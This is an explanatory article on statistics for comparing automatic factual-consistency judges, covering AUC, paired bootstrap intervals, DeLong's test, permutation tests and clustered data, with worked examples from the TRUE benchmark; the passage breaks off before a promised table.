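# Comparing automatic judges across several corpora: bootstrap confidence intervals for AUC differences and the limits of averages

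## Automatic judges, labelled corpora and the area under the ROC curve

An automatic judge is a program that scores text for some quality, such as factual consistency. A text is factually consistent if everything it states agrees with a source document, such as the article that a summary condenses. Language models write fluently even when they get their source wrong, and people are too slow and expensive to check every output, so developers use judges to compare systems and filter out faulty text. A judge may be a small classifier or a large language model (LLM) prompted to give a verdict.

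Automatic judges make mistakes, and we can count them by running the judges on texts that people have already checked. Or Honovich and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, Google and Meta assembled *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark of such texts. In a typical item, a news report gives the American activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 92, and an automatic summary of the report gives it as 87. The summary is labelled "inconsistent", so a good judge should score it low. A corpus is a collection of such items, each with a source, a text and a yes-or-no label from a human, and a benchmark is a set of corpora.

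### From scores to a curve

The labels are yes or no, but most judges return a number. The simplest way to turn that number into a verdict is to set a threshold, so that the judge accepts every text that scores at least, say, 0.5. The true positive rate is then the share of good texts that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of bad texts that it accepts. Medical statistics calls the true positive rate sensitivity. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is one minus the false positive rate.

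Six texts are enough to see how this works. Here are the scores that two judges give them:

| Text | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | good | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | good | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | bad | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | bad | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, judge A accepts two of the three good texts and one of the three bad ones. At 0.8 it accepts the same two good texts and none of the bad ones. At 0.4 it accepts all three good texts and one bad one. The best threshold depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, which differs from user to user.

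The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, avoids the choice of a threshold by showing every threshold at once. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for ROC analysis, traces the idea back to the detection of radar signals. Judge A's curve starts in the bottom left corner and climbs to 2/3 before any bad text passes the threshold. It moves right to 1/3 when text 4 passes, climbs to 1 when text 3 passes, and then runs flat to the right-hand edge. The area under the curve, or AUC, consists of a strip of width 1/3 and height 2/3 and another of width 2/3 and height 1, so it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

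There is an easier way to get the same number. Draw one good text and one bad text at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge gives the good one the higher score, with a tie counting one half. If a corpus has n1 good texts and n0 bad ones, it has n1·n0 such pairs, and

AUC = (1 / (n1·n0)) × (number of pairs in the right order + ½ × number of tied pairs)

The six texts make nine pairs of one good and one bad text. Judge A scores texts 1 and 2 above all three bad texts, which gives six correct pairs. It scores text 3 at 0.4, above the bad texts at 0.3 and 0.1 but below the one at 0.5, which gives two more. Its AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.889. Judge B scores text 1 above all three bad texts, text 2 above two of them (the third scores 0.7) and text 3 above only one, so its AUC is 6/9, or 0.667.

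A judge that orders every pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5. Many papers multiply this number by 100. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so judges that use different scales can still be compared. The ROC curve also doesn't shift with the proportion of good texts, and Robin and colleagues point out that this makes results easier to compare across data sets.

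A judge with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that the judge Jev has an AUC of 0.976 on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth, a corpus of hallucinations, which means that it ranks those texts nearly perfectly. At a threshold of 0.5, however, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught, is only 0.522 out of 1.

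### Yes-or-no verdicts and coarse scores

Some judges return only yes or no. A pair of one good and one bad text then comes out in the right order when the judge accepts the good text and rejects the bad one. Write TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates, and the probability of this is TPR × TNR. The pair is a tie when the judge accepts both texts or rejects both, with probability TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR. Add half of the second expression to the first, and the products cancel:

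AUC = ½ × (TPR + TNR)

The right-hand side is balanced accuracy, so AUC equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no judge. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) gives this derivation and a worked example in which a test flags 50 of 85 positive cases and clears 52 of 84 negative ones. Its AUC is 0.604 when ties count one half and 0.364 when they count zero. Most of the software Muschelli tried uses the half-credit rule, but two Stata commands gave the two different answers on identical data. Anyone who publishes an AUC for a yes-or-no judge should therefore state the tie rule.

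Converting scores to verdicts can also hide a real difference. In the six-text example, with a threshold of 0.5, judges A and B each accept two good texts and one bad one. Both therefore have a balanced accuracy of 2/3, although A's AUC is 8/9 and B's is 6/9. Two judges can also have the same balanced accuracy but opposite tendencies to accept or reject. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with a smaller specialist model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on the ExpertQA corpus. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The specialist had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy.

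Many LLM judges fall between these extremes and grade on a short scale such as 1 to 5. If we convert judge A's scores to that scale (multiply by 4, add 1, round), the good texts get 5, 4 and 3, and the bad ones get 3, 2 and 1. The one pair that A had ordered wrongly is now a tie, which raises the AUC to 8.5/9. This increase is luck, because ties usually lower a decent judge's AUC by replacing pairs that it would mostly have ordered correctly.

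In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLMs grade pairs of answers from 1 to 9, where one answer in each pair was better according to the benchmark. Tied grades kept GPT-4o from identifying the better answer in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in 35%. With a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's share of ties rose slightly, to 20%.

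Using the probabilities behind the printed grade did help. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible grade before it prints one, and the probability-weighted average is a much finer score. Suppose one answer gets a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and another gets a 4 with 90% and a 5 with 10%. Both receive a printed grade of 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 4.1. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the printed grade can lose information in this way. On the pairs that GPT-4o had tied, Wang and colleagues found that the average picked the better answer 72% of the time, whereas a tie earns only half credit. Two AUCs for the same LLM judge can therefore differ because one team used printed grades and the other used probabilities.

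### Sampling error and confidence intervals

A corpus is a sample, so the same judge would have had a somewhat different AUC if the annotators had labelled a different few hundred texts of the same kind. This chance variation is called sampling error, and with six texts it is very large. Replacing text 3 with another good text could put judge A's AUC anywhere from 6/9 to 1. Sampling error is smaller in larger corpora, but the number of examples with the rarer label limits how much it shrinks. Jev's AUC of 0.976 in *Just Ask Jev* is based on only 12 positive examples, so moving just one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by a twelfth, or 0.083.

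A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many corpora from the same source and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, which here is the AUC that the judge would have on an unlimited supply of such texts. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. A method's coverage is the proportion of its intervals that actually contain the true value, and it can fall below the nominal 95%.

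Such intervals are common on leaderboards. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 69.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at answering from a supplied document. Intervals have been less common in comparisons of AUCs, and Robin and colleagues complained in 2011 that researchers often compared AUCs without any proper statistical analysis.

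### TRUE: eleven corpora and two judges

Before 2022, developers of consistency judges mostly tested them on a single task, usually summarization or dialogue. To find out whether a judge that works on one task works on others, Honovich and colleagues gathered eleven existing corpora from four task families and converted all the labels to one format. A text counts as consistent only if all its factual content agrees with the source, whether or not that content is true.

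The conversion took some decisions, so a "good" text is not exactly the same thing in every corpus. AUC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers have to cut a graded outcome at some threshold first, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains. In the summarization corpus SummEval, three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5, and *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. PAWS is a corpus of paraphrases, originally labelled by whether two sentences mean the same thing. Consistency is slightly different, since a sentence that repeats half of its source is faithful to it without being a paraphrase.

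Two of the judges in *TRUE* make a useful pair because they work so differently. ANLI is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The team trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on the Adversarial NLI dataset, after which the judge is named. ANLI's score is the probability that the source entails the whole generated text.

Q2 uses questions and answers instead. One model picks out spans of the generated text, such as a name or a number, and writes a question that each span answers. Another model answers the same questions from the source. An entailment model compares the two sets of answers, and Q2 combines the results into one score. For the Schlafly summary, the answer to a question about her age would be 87 from the summary and 92 from the source. Q2's weakness is that a text with one small error among many correct details still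 scores high, because most of the answers match.

The table gives their AUCs, times 100, on the development data. (Q2 is also the name of one of the corpora, which came out of the same 2021 project as the judge.)

| Task family | Corpus | Examples | Share consistent | ANLI | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | FRANK | 671 | 33.2% | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Summarization | SummEval | 1,600 | 81.6% | 80.5 | 78.8 |
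| Summarization | MNBM | 2,500 | 10.2% | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Summarization | QAGS-CNNDM | 235 | 48.1% | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Summarization | QAGS-XSum | 239 | 48.5% | 83.8 | 70.9 |
| Dialogue | BEGIN | 836 | 33.7% | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| Dialogue | Q2 corpus | 1,088 | 57.7% | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| Dialogue | DialFact | 8,689 | 38.5% | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| Fact verification | FEVER | 18,209 | 35.1% | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| Fact verification | VitaminC | 63,054 | 49.9% | 88.3 | 81.4 |
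| Paraphrasing | PAWS | 8,000 | 44.2% | 86.4 | 89.7 |

The largest corpus is more than 250 times the size of the smallest. The label balance also varies widely, with about one summary in ten labelled consistent in MNBM and four in five in SummEval. ANLI has the higher AUC on seven corpora and Q2 on four. ANLI's largest lead is 12.9 points, on the 239 summaries of QAGS-XSum, and Q2's largest is 8.4 points, on DialFact.

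### Judges and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose LLMs are now used for much of the judging once done with ANLI and Q2. In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as the judges for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers based on a document. They chose the new judges by testing about a dozen combinations of model and prompt on 320 responses that people had rated. They scored each combination by macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for good and for bad responses. The winners scored 65.3 and 65.2, and the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older prompt, scored 64.9. With 320 examples, gaps that small could easily be noise.

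Entailment models are still used, now often alongside an LLM. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) makes answers progressively more wrong and checks whether a judge's score falls accordingly, so a correlation near −1 is ideal. An LLM judge built on the small model Gemma 3 4B reached −0.63, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.58. A combination of Gemma 3 12B and an entailment model reached −0.82 (−0.85 to −0.79). The intervals don't overlap, but the second method also used an LLM three times the size, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the entailment model.

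The benchmarks have also changed. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* tracks how well LLMs check statements against evidence documents. It covers eleven corpora and, as Godbole and Jia describe, ranks judges by their average balanced accuracy. *MARCH* (2026), a method for training a small LLM to check facts, uses RAGTruth, FaithBench, ContextualJudgeBench and FACTS Grounding, and reports accuracy for some of its tests. *Just Ask Jev* still uses AUC on RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits.

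Small specialist judges remain in use because they are cheap. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters and put its cost at 10 cents for about 1,200 verdicts, against $15.30 for GPT-5.2. They compared it with LLMs such as GPT-5.2, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and with the specialist judges MiniCheck, FactCG and ClearCheck, on eleven corpora from LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer. FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, and GPT-5.2 had 86.1. Si and colleagues state, based on this 0.3-point difference, that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2.

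## The paired bootstrap interval for a difference in AUC

On the 235 summaries of QAGS-CNNDM, Q2's AUC is 1.4 points higher than ANLI's. Sampling error could explain a gap that small, so the comparison needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap is the most general way to compute one. It draws thousands of artificial corpora from the existing one to estimate how much the gap varies, because labeling thousands of new corpora would be too expensive.

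### The algorithm

Take judges A and B and a corpus of N labelled texts.

1. Compute both AUCs on the whole corpus and subtract B's from A's. This is the observed difference.
2. Draw N texts at random with replacement, so that some texts come up several times and others not at all. Each text keeps its label and both judges' scores.
3. Compute A's AUC and B's AUC on this one draw, and store the difference.
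4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the stored differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Statisticians call each pass through steps 2 and 3 a replicate. The interval is "paired" because both judges are scored on the same draw.

In the six-text example from the previous section, A's AUC was 8/9 and B's was 6/9, so the observed difference is 2/9, or 0.222. Judge A puts one pair in the wrong order, ranking good text 3 below bad text 4. Judge B gets three pairs wrong: text 2 below text 4, text 3 below text 4, and text 3 below text 5.

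Suppose the computer draws texts 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. There are still nine pairs of a good and a bad text, counting repeats. A's one mistake occurs once, so its AUC is 8/9. B's mistake on texts 2 and 4 counts twice, the one on 3 and 4 once, and the one on 3 and 5 twice. B therefore has five wrong pairs and an AUC of 4/9, so the stored difference is 4/9. If the next draw is 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6, each judge gets only the pair of texts 3 and 4 wrong. Both AUCs are 8/9 and the stored difference is 0.

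A real corpus has far too many possible draws to list. But if we always draw three good and three bad texts, this one has only 27 × 27 = 729, and we can count them all:

| Difference, A minus B | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | 151 | 126 | 216 | 120 | 72 | 18 | 24 | 2 |

Cutting off 2.5% of the draws at each end, or about 18, leaves an interval from 0 to 0.667. The interval includes 0, so six texts aren't enough to separate the judges. The table also shows that no draw puts B ahead, because B never gets a pair right that A gets wrong. Such pairs would probably turn up with more texts, but the bootstrap is limited to reusing the texts already in the corpus.

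### Drawing within each label class

The count above used a stratified bootstrap, which draws the good texts and the bad texts separately and so keeps their numbers fixed. This is the default in pROC, Robin and colleagues' R package. The alternative is to draw from all the texts at once and let the numbers vary. With our six texts, one draw in 32 would then contain only good texts or only bad ones, and would have no AUC. The pROC manual page *Compare two ROC curves* explains that the software ignores such draws and prints a warning, and it recommends stratifying when the labels are very unbalanced.

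Carpenter and Bithell (2000) advise in *Bootstrap confidence intervals* that resampling should imitate the way the data arose. For most summarization corpora, annotators labelled whatever the systems had produced, and nobody decided in advance how many summaries would be consistent. Drawing from all the texts together imitates this better than drawing separately from the consistent and inconsistent ones. In MNBM, where 255 of 2,500 summaries are consistent, each resample would then usually contain between 225 and 285 consistent summaries. VitaminC is closer to a stratified design, because its annotators wrote facts in pairs, one that a sentence supports and one that it refutes.

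Letting the share of good texts vary between resamples rarely matters much in a corpus with plenty of both labels. A judge's expected AUC doesn't depend on that share, so this variation adds very little to the spread of the differences.

### Percentile, normal and BCa intervals

Several methods turn the stored differences into an interval. Step 5 gives the percentile interval, the easiest to explain. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls it "quick-and-dirty" and warns that it is too short in small samples.

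The normal interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the bootstrap estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the stored differences. Because the interval uses only this standard deviation from the stored differences, it is symmetric around the observed difference even when they are not. For the six texts the standard error is 0.174, so the interval runs from −0.118 to 0.563.

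The reverse percentile interval, also called the basic interval, takes the distances of the stored differences from the observed difference and reverses their direction. If replicates tend to exceed the observed difference, the observed difference probably exceeds the true one too. The lower end is twice the observed difference minus the 97.5th percentile of the stored differences, and the upper end is twice the observed difference minus the 2.5th. Here the interval runs from −0.222 to 0.444. Carpenter and Bithell consider the logic natural but the results often poor, because the replicates' errors can be distributed quite differently from the real estimate's error.

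The same 729 draws give a lower end of 0, −0.118 or −0.222, depending on the method. With hundreds of texts of each label, the three methods usually give similar intervals. If they don't, the stored differences are skewed or off-centre, and the analyst should look at a histogram of them.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval was designed for skewed cases. Like the percentile method, it takes its endpoints from the sorted replicates, but it adjusts which percentiles it uses. The first correction depends on the share of replicates that fall below the observed difference, and has no effect when that share is 50%. The second, the acceleration, allows for a standard error that changes with the size of the true difference. If the share is 60% and the acceleration is zero, the endpoints are the 7.3rd and 99.3rd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. Bestgen (2022), in *Please,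 Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, uses BCa to compare language-processing systems and describes it as quite accurate, even for skewed distributions, unless the test set is very small.

Another option is the double bootstrap, which resamples every replicate again to estimate how often the intervals contain the true difference, then adjusts them accordingly. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) compared bootstrap methods in simulations and found it the best overall, except in the smallest samples. The double bootstrap requires a lot of computation, since 2,000 replicates with 1,000 further draws each means two million draws per comparison.

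pROC's bootstrap comparison is a test of the normal type. It divides the observed difference by the standard deviation of the stored differences and looks up the result in the normal distribution. Version 1.18.5 returns a confidence interval for the difference only with DeLong's test, described below, so anyone who wants a bootstrap interval has to write the loop. This takes about ten lines of code.

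### How many replicates

Carpenter and Bithell report that most practitioners recommend 1,000 to 2,000 replicates for a 95% interval. They find 1,999 more convenient than 2,000 because the percentiles fall exactly on the 50th and 1,950th stored differences. pROC uses 2,000 by default. In Robin and colleagues' experience, 2,000 replicates stabilize only the first significant digit of a result, and stabilizing the second takes 10,000.

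With 2,000 bootstrap replicates, about 50 should fall below the true 2.5th percentile of all possible draws, but by chance the number can easily be 36 or 64. This moves the end of the interval by up to about 0.12 standard errors, or 0.3 points on a corpus where the standard error is 2.7 points. With 10,000 replicates, the shift is less than half as large. Running 10,000 takes little computation, since the judges don't have to run again and the computer only re-sorts existing scores.

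However, more replicates don't make up for a small corpus. Carpenter and Bithell distinguish Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a limited number of replicates, from bootstrap error, which comes from using the corpus in place of the population. With a million replicates, the interval for our six texts would still be about 0 to 0.667.

### Why pairing matters

Let a be the error in A's estimated AUC, meaning the estimate minus the true value, and let b be the error in B's. The error in the difference is then a − b, and

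(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Average this over all the corpora that researchers might have drawn. The average of a² is A's variance, the average of b² is B's, and the average of ab is their covariance. (The estimates are right on average, so no other terms appear.) Therefore

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is usually positive, because the judges score the same texts. If a corpus contains many difficult summaries, both AUCs are low, and the shared drop partly cancels in the difference. Over the 729 draws of the six-text example, A's AUC has a variance of 16/729, B's has 42/729, and their covariance is 18/729. The variance of the difference is (16 + 42 − 36)/729 = 22/729, and its square root is the 0.174 used above.

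Suppose a programmer mistakenly draws separate sets of texts for A and for B. The covariance disappears, the variance becomes 58/729, and the standard error rises to 0.282, which makes the interval 60% wider than it should be.

People make a similar mistake when they compute a separate 95% interval for each judge and check whether the two overlap. If both AUCs have a standard error of s, each interval extends 1.96s on either side of its estimate, so the AUCs must be more than 3.92s apart for the intervals not to overlap. But if the estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is s × √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.5 this equals s, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96s, which is half the gap needed under the overlap rule.

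| Correlation between the two AUCs | Gap needed, paired interval | Gap needed, no overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77s | 3.92s | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.96s | 3.92s | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.88s | 3.92s | 4.5 |

Checking whether the separate intervals overlap loses a lot of power. If the true gap is 3s and the correlation is 0.5, the paired interval excludes zero in about 85% of corpora, while the separate intervals fail to overlap in only 18%. If two such intervals don't overlap, the paired interval also excludes zero, but if they do overlap, it may or may not.

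### How corpus size limits precision

To estimate the standard error of a single AUC we don't need the raw scores. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUC, written θ, and the numbers of good and bad texts, n1 and n0:

SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − θ²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − θ²)] / (n1·n0) )

Q1 (no relation to the judge Q2) is the probability that two random good texts both outscore one random bad text. The other term, also unfortunately called Q2, is the probability that one good text outscores two bad ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the exact distribution makes little difference. They recommend a convenient approximation, which is slightly cautious for AUCs of 0.8 and above:

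Q1 = θ / (2 − θ) and Q2 = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

For the judge Q2 on QAGS-CNNDM, θ is 0.835. Of the 235 summaries, 113 (48.1%) are good and 122 are bad. The formula gives a standard error of 0.027, or 2.7 points, and a 95% interval from 78.2 to 88.8. For ANLI on the 63,054 examples of VitaminC, the standard error is 0.14 points, about a twentieth as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the corpus size, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

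With an assumption about the correlation, the covariance formula turns these standard errors into approximate intervals for the difference between ANLI and Q2. The published table doesn't give the correlation, so here are two possibilities:

| Corpus | Examples | ANLI minus Q2, points | 95% interval, correlation 0 | 95% interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNNDM | 235 | −1.4 | −9.0 to 6.2 | −6.8 to 4.0 |
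| QAGS-XSum | 239 | 12.9 | 4.6 to 21.2 | 6.9 to 18.9 |
| VitaminC | 63,054 | 6.9 | 6.5 to 7.3 | 6.6 to 7.2 |

Q2's lead on QAGS-CNNDM could easily be noise, since even a correlation of 0.9 would leave zero inside the interval. ANLI clearly leads on QAGS-XSum despite the small corpus, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. All of these intervals assume that the examples are independent, which may not hold, as the next section discusses.

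The formula can also be used to estimate how large a corpus needs to be. Suppose Q2 really is 1.4 points better on summaries like those in QAGS-CNNDM. At a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 3,400 good and 3,400 bad summaries, 29 times the size of the corpus, for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero. Hanley and McNeil published a table of such sample sizes for two methods tested on separate sets of cases. According to the table, a one-sided 5% test needs 176 cases of each kind per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900. They warn against using the table when both methods are tested on the same cases, because a paired analysis is much more powerful.

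The formula can also help us interpret an unclear methods section. *TRUE* used a bootstrap to test the best judge on each corpus against the second best, and describes the procedure only as "interval comparison", which could mean either the overlap rule or intervals for the difference. It probably computed intervals for the difference, which is the right method, because it marks a gap of only 3.5 points as significant at the 5% level. That gap is on the dialogue corpus called Q2, where the judge Q2 scored 80.9 and the runner-up, a sentence-by-sentence entailment judge called SummaC, scored 77.4. Separate 95% intervals would need a gap of about 5.2 points not to overlap. Because *TRUE* compared only the top two judges on each corpus, it never directly tested most of the gaps between ANLI and Q2, including the 12.9-point gap on QAGS-XSum, where SummaC came second.

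### DeLong's test

The bootstrap estimates the variance of the difference by brute force. DeLong's test, from the 1988 paper *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, calculates it directly. For each good text, find the share of bad texts that score below it. For each bad text, find the share of good texts that score above it. Do this for both judges and subtract:

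| Text | Label | Judge A | Judge B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | good | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | good | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | bad | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | bad | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column averages 2/9 within each class, which is the difference in AUC. The column's sample variance is 1/27 in each class. Dividing each variance by the number of texts in the class and adding the results gives the variance of the difference, 1/81 + 1/81 = 2/81. This already includes the covariance, because we took the difference between the judges text by text. The standard error is 0.157, compared with 0.174 from the bootstrap. The difference is 1.41 standard errors from zero, so the two-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the judges were equally good, is 0.16.

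DeLong's test assumes independent examples and enough of them for the AUC difference to be roughly normally distributed. Under those conditions it agrees well with the bootstrap. Robin and colleagues found a very good correlation between the p-values of the two tests. *Validation of Two-Sample Bootstrap in ROC Analysis on Large Datasets Using AURC* (Wu, Martin and Kacker, 2010) compared bootstrap standard errors of single AUCs with ones from an exact formula and found only small discrepancies. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) simulated pairs of equally good models 20,000 times. DeLong's test gave a false alarm in about 5% of trials, the intended rate, even with only 50 cases in each class.

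DeLong's method is also fast because the algorithm sorts the scores instead of comparing every pair. This matters on VitaminC, which has nearly a billion pairs. The pROC software uses DeLong's method whenever possible, according to its current manual, *Display and Analyze ROC Curves* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025).

Both methods fail when the two judges order every pair correctly. Each bootstrap replicate and each row of DeLong's table then gives a difference of zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and pROC reports a p-value of 1. Its manual page calls this misleading, since another sample could well show a difference between the judges.

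Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict dementia from health records. On 853 people, the best version of Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.849 and the best version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 0.839, and a paired DeLong test gave p = 0.235. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for the difference and a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.7 points. If about a fifth of those people developed dementia, as in the whole cohort, each AUC on its own has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.9 points. The correlation between the two AUC estimates would then be almost 0.9, and the overlap rule would require a difference about four times as large as the paired test does.

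### The paired permutation test

As Hesterberg explains, the bootstrap distribution is centred on the observed difference, while a permutation distribution is centred on zero because the permutation test assumes there is no difference. If two judges are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them gave which score. Each shuffle therefore swaps A's and B's scores on each text with probability one half, then recomputes the difference in AUC. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

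Judges often use different scales, and swapping a 0.7 for a 4 out of 5 would be meaningless, so the usual remedy is to replace each judge's scores with ranks before swapping. In our example, texts 1 and 6 have the same rank from both judges, so only the other four swaps matter, and these make 16 combinations. Two of the 16 give a difference of 2/9 or more in size, so the p-value is 0.125. Braun and Alonzo (2008), in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves*, instead shuffle the labels separately within each method, so no score moves from one scale to the other.

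The swapping test doesn't rely on a normal distribution, which makes it attractive for small corpora. But its null hypothesis is that the judges are interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal AUCs. If one judge is better at high thresholds and the other at low ones, their AUCs can be equal even though the judges aren't interchangeable. The test also doesn't directly give an interval.

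For most purposes, the strongest argument for the bootstrap or DeLong is that they give a confidence interval for the difference. Bestgen compared five systems that detect opinions in laptop reviews. BERT-SPC was almost 5 points more accurate than MemNet, a significant difference, but the interval ran from 1.3 to 8 points, so the improvement could be large or barely worth having. Bestgen also found two differences whose intervals had almost the same lower end, although a table of p-values would have shown one as significant and the other as not.

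### Partial areas and averages

The bootstrap's main advantage is that step 3 can compute any statistic, such as the partial AUC, which is the area under part of the ROC curve. A developer who can let through at most 10% of bad texts doesn't need the part of the curve where the false positive rate is above 10%. pROC's version of DeLong's test can't handle partial AUCs, but the bootstrap can, by computing the partial AUC in every replicate.

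Restricting the AUC to part of the curve can change the result. Robin and colleagues analysed 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage and compared a clinical score with a blood marker as predictors of a poor outcome. Where specificity was at least 90%, the partial areas were 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10%, and the bootstrap p-value was 0.8. Where sensitivity was at least 90%, they were 4.3% and 1.4%, with a p-value of 0.005. The doctors needed high specificity, so neither predictor was shown to be better for their purpose.

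The bootstrap also handles an average over several corpora. In each replicate, we redraw the texts within each corpus, compute the paired difference for each corpus, and store the average of these differences. If the corpora share no texts, we can also combine their DeLong variances by summing them and dividing by the square of the number of corpora. The bootstrap needs no new formula, and it works equally well for a median, a pooled AUC or an F1 score.

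### Fixed judges and unseen data

The bootstrap, DeLong's test and the permutation test all treat the judges as fixed and estimate only how much the difference in AUC would vary with other test examples. ANLI is one training run of one model, and another run with a different random seed would have a somewhat different AUC. Rewriting an LLM judge's prompt would also change its AUC somewhat. An interval for "ANLI against Q2" therefore applies only to these two particular judges. To compare two training methods, researchers have to train several judges with each method and account for the variation between them.

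All three also need test data that was not used in training. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier simulations that applied DeLong's test to the same data used to fit the models. The test almost never found a difference, and the researchers who ran those simulations blamed the AUC. *TRUE* contains a case in which such overlap inflates a judge's score instead. SummaC has an AUC of 97.9 on VitaminC, almost 10 points above ANLI, but it was trained on VitaminC, so the team struck out the result. A bootstrap interval for that lead would have been very narrow, but it would not have shown whether the lead holds on new texts. The same can happen with an LLM judge whose training data included a public corpus, and the overlap is then much harder to detect.

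Choosing a judge by its test score causes a milder form of the problem. Su and colleagues trained 36 versions of each model and ran each version with seven settings for how it picks its output words. They evaluated all 252 combinations per model on the same 853 people, then compared the best combination from each model. Part of each winner's AUC is probably due to luck with those 853 people, and DeLong's test doesn't account for this because it assumes the two models were chosen in advance.

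## When the interval is too narrow: dependent examples and small corpora

SummEval has 1,600 rows, one per summary, but the summaries cover only 100 news articles, each summarized by the same 16 systems. A bootstrap that resamples rows treats them as independent. Suppose one article contains many similar figures, and Q2's question-answering model confuses them. Q2 may then misjudge all 16 summaries of that article, which would lower its AUC relative to ANLI's. The bootstrap would treat these as 16 independent errors, even though they share one cause.

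Examples that share a source form a cluster. Redrawing individual rows breaks up these clusters. Each resample contains about 10 of the 16 summaries of each article, and the chance of a given article being missing is about one in ten million. But a new corpus would have 100 different articles. The replicates therefore hardly show how much the difference in AUC depends on which articles happened to be in the corpus, so the interval is too narrow.

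### What clustering costs

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to text classifiers tested on several texts per person:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of texts per cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

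For a difference in AUC, ρ applies to each text's contribution to the difference, listed in the last column of the DeLong table in the previous section. If a hard article lowers both judges' performance equally, the effect mostly cancels and ρ is small, but ρ is larger if only one judge is affected. We can't calculate ρ from the published AUCs of ANLI and Q2, so the table below gives intervals for ANLI's 1.7-point lead on SummEval at several values of ρ. The intervals are approximate and assume, as before, a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUC estimates.

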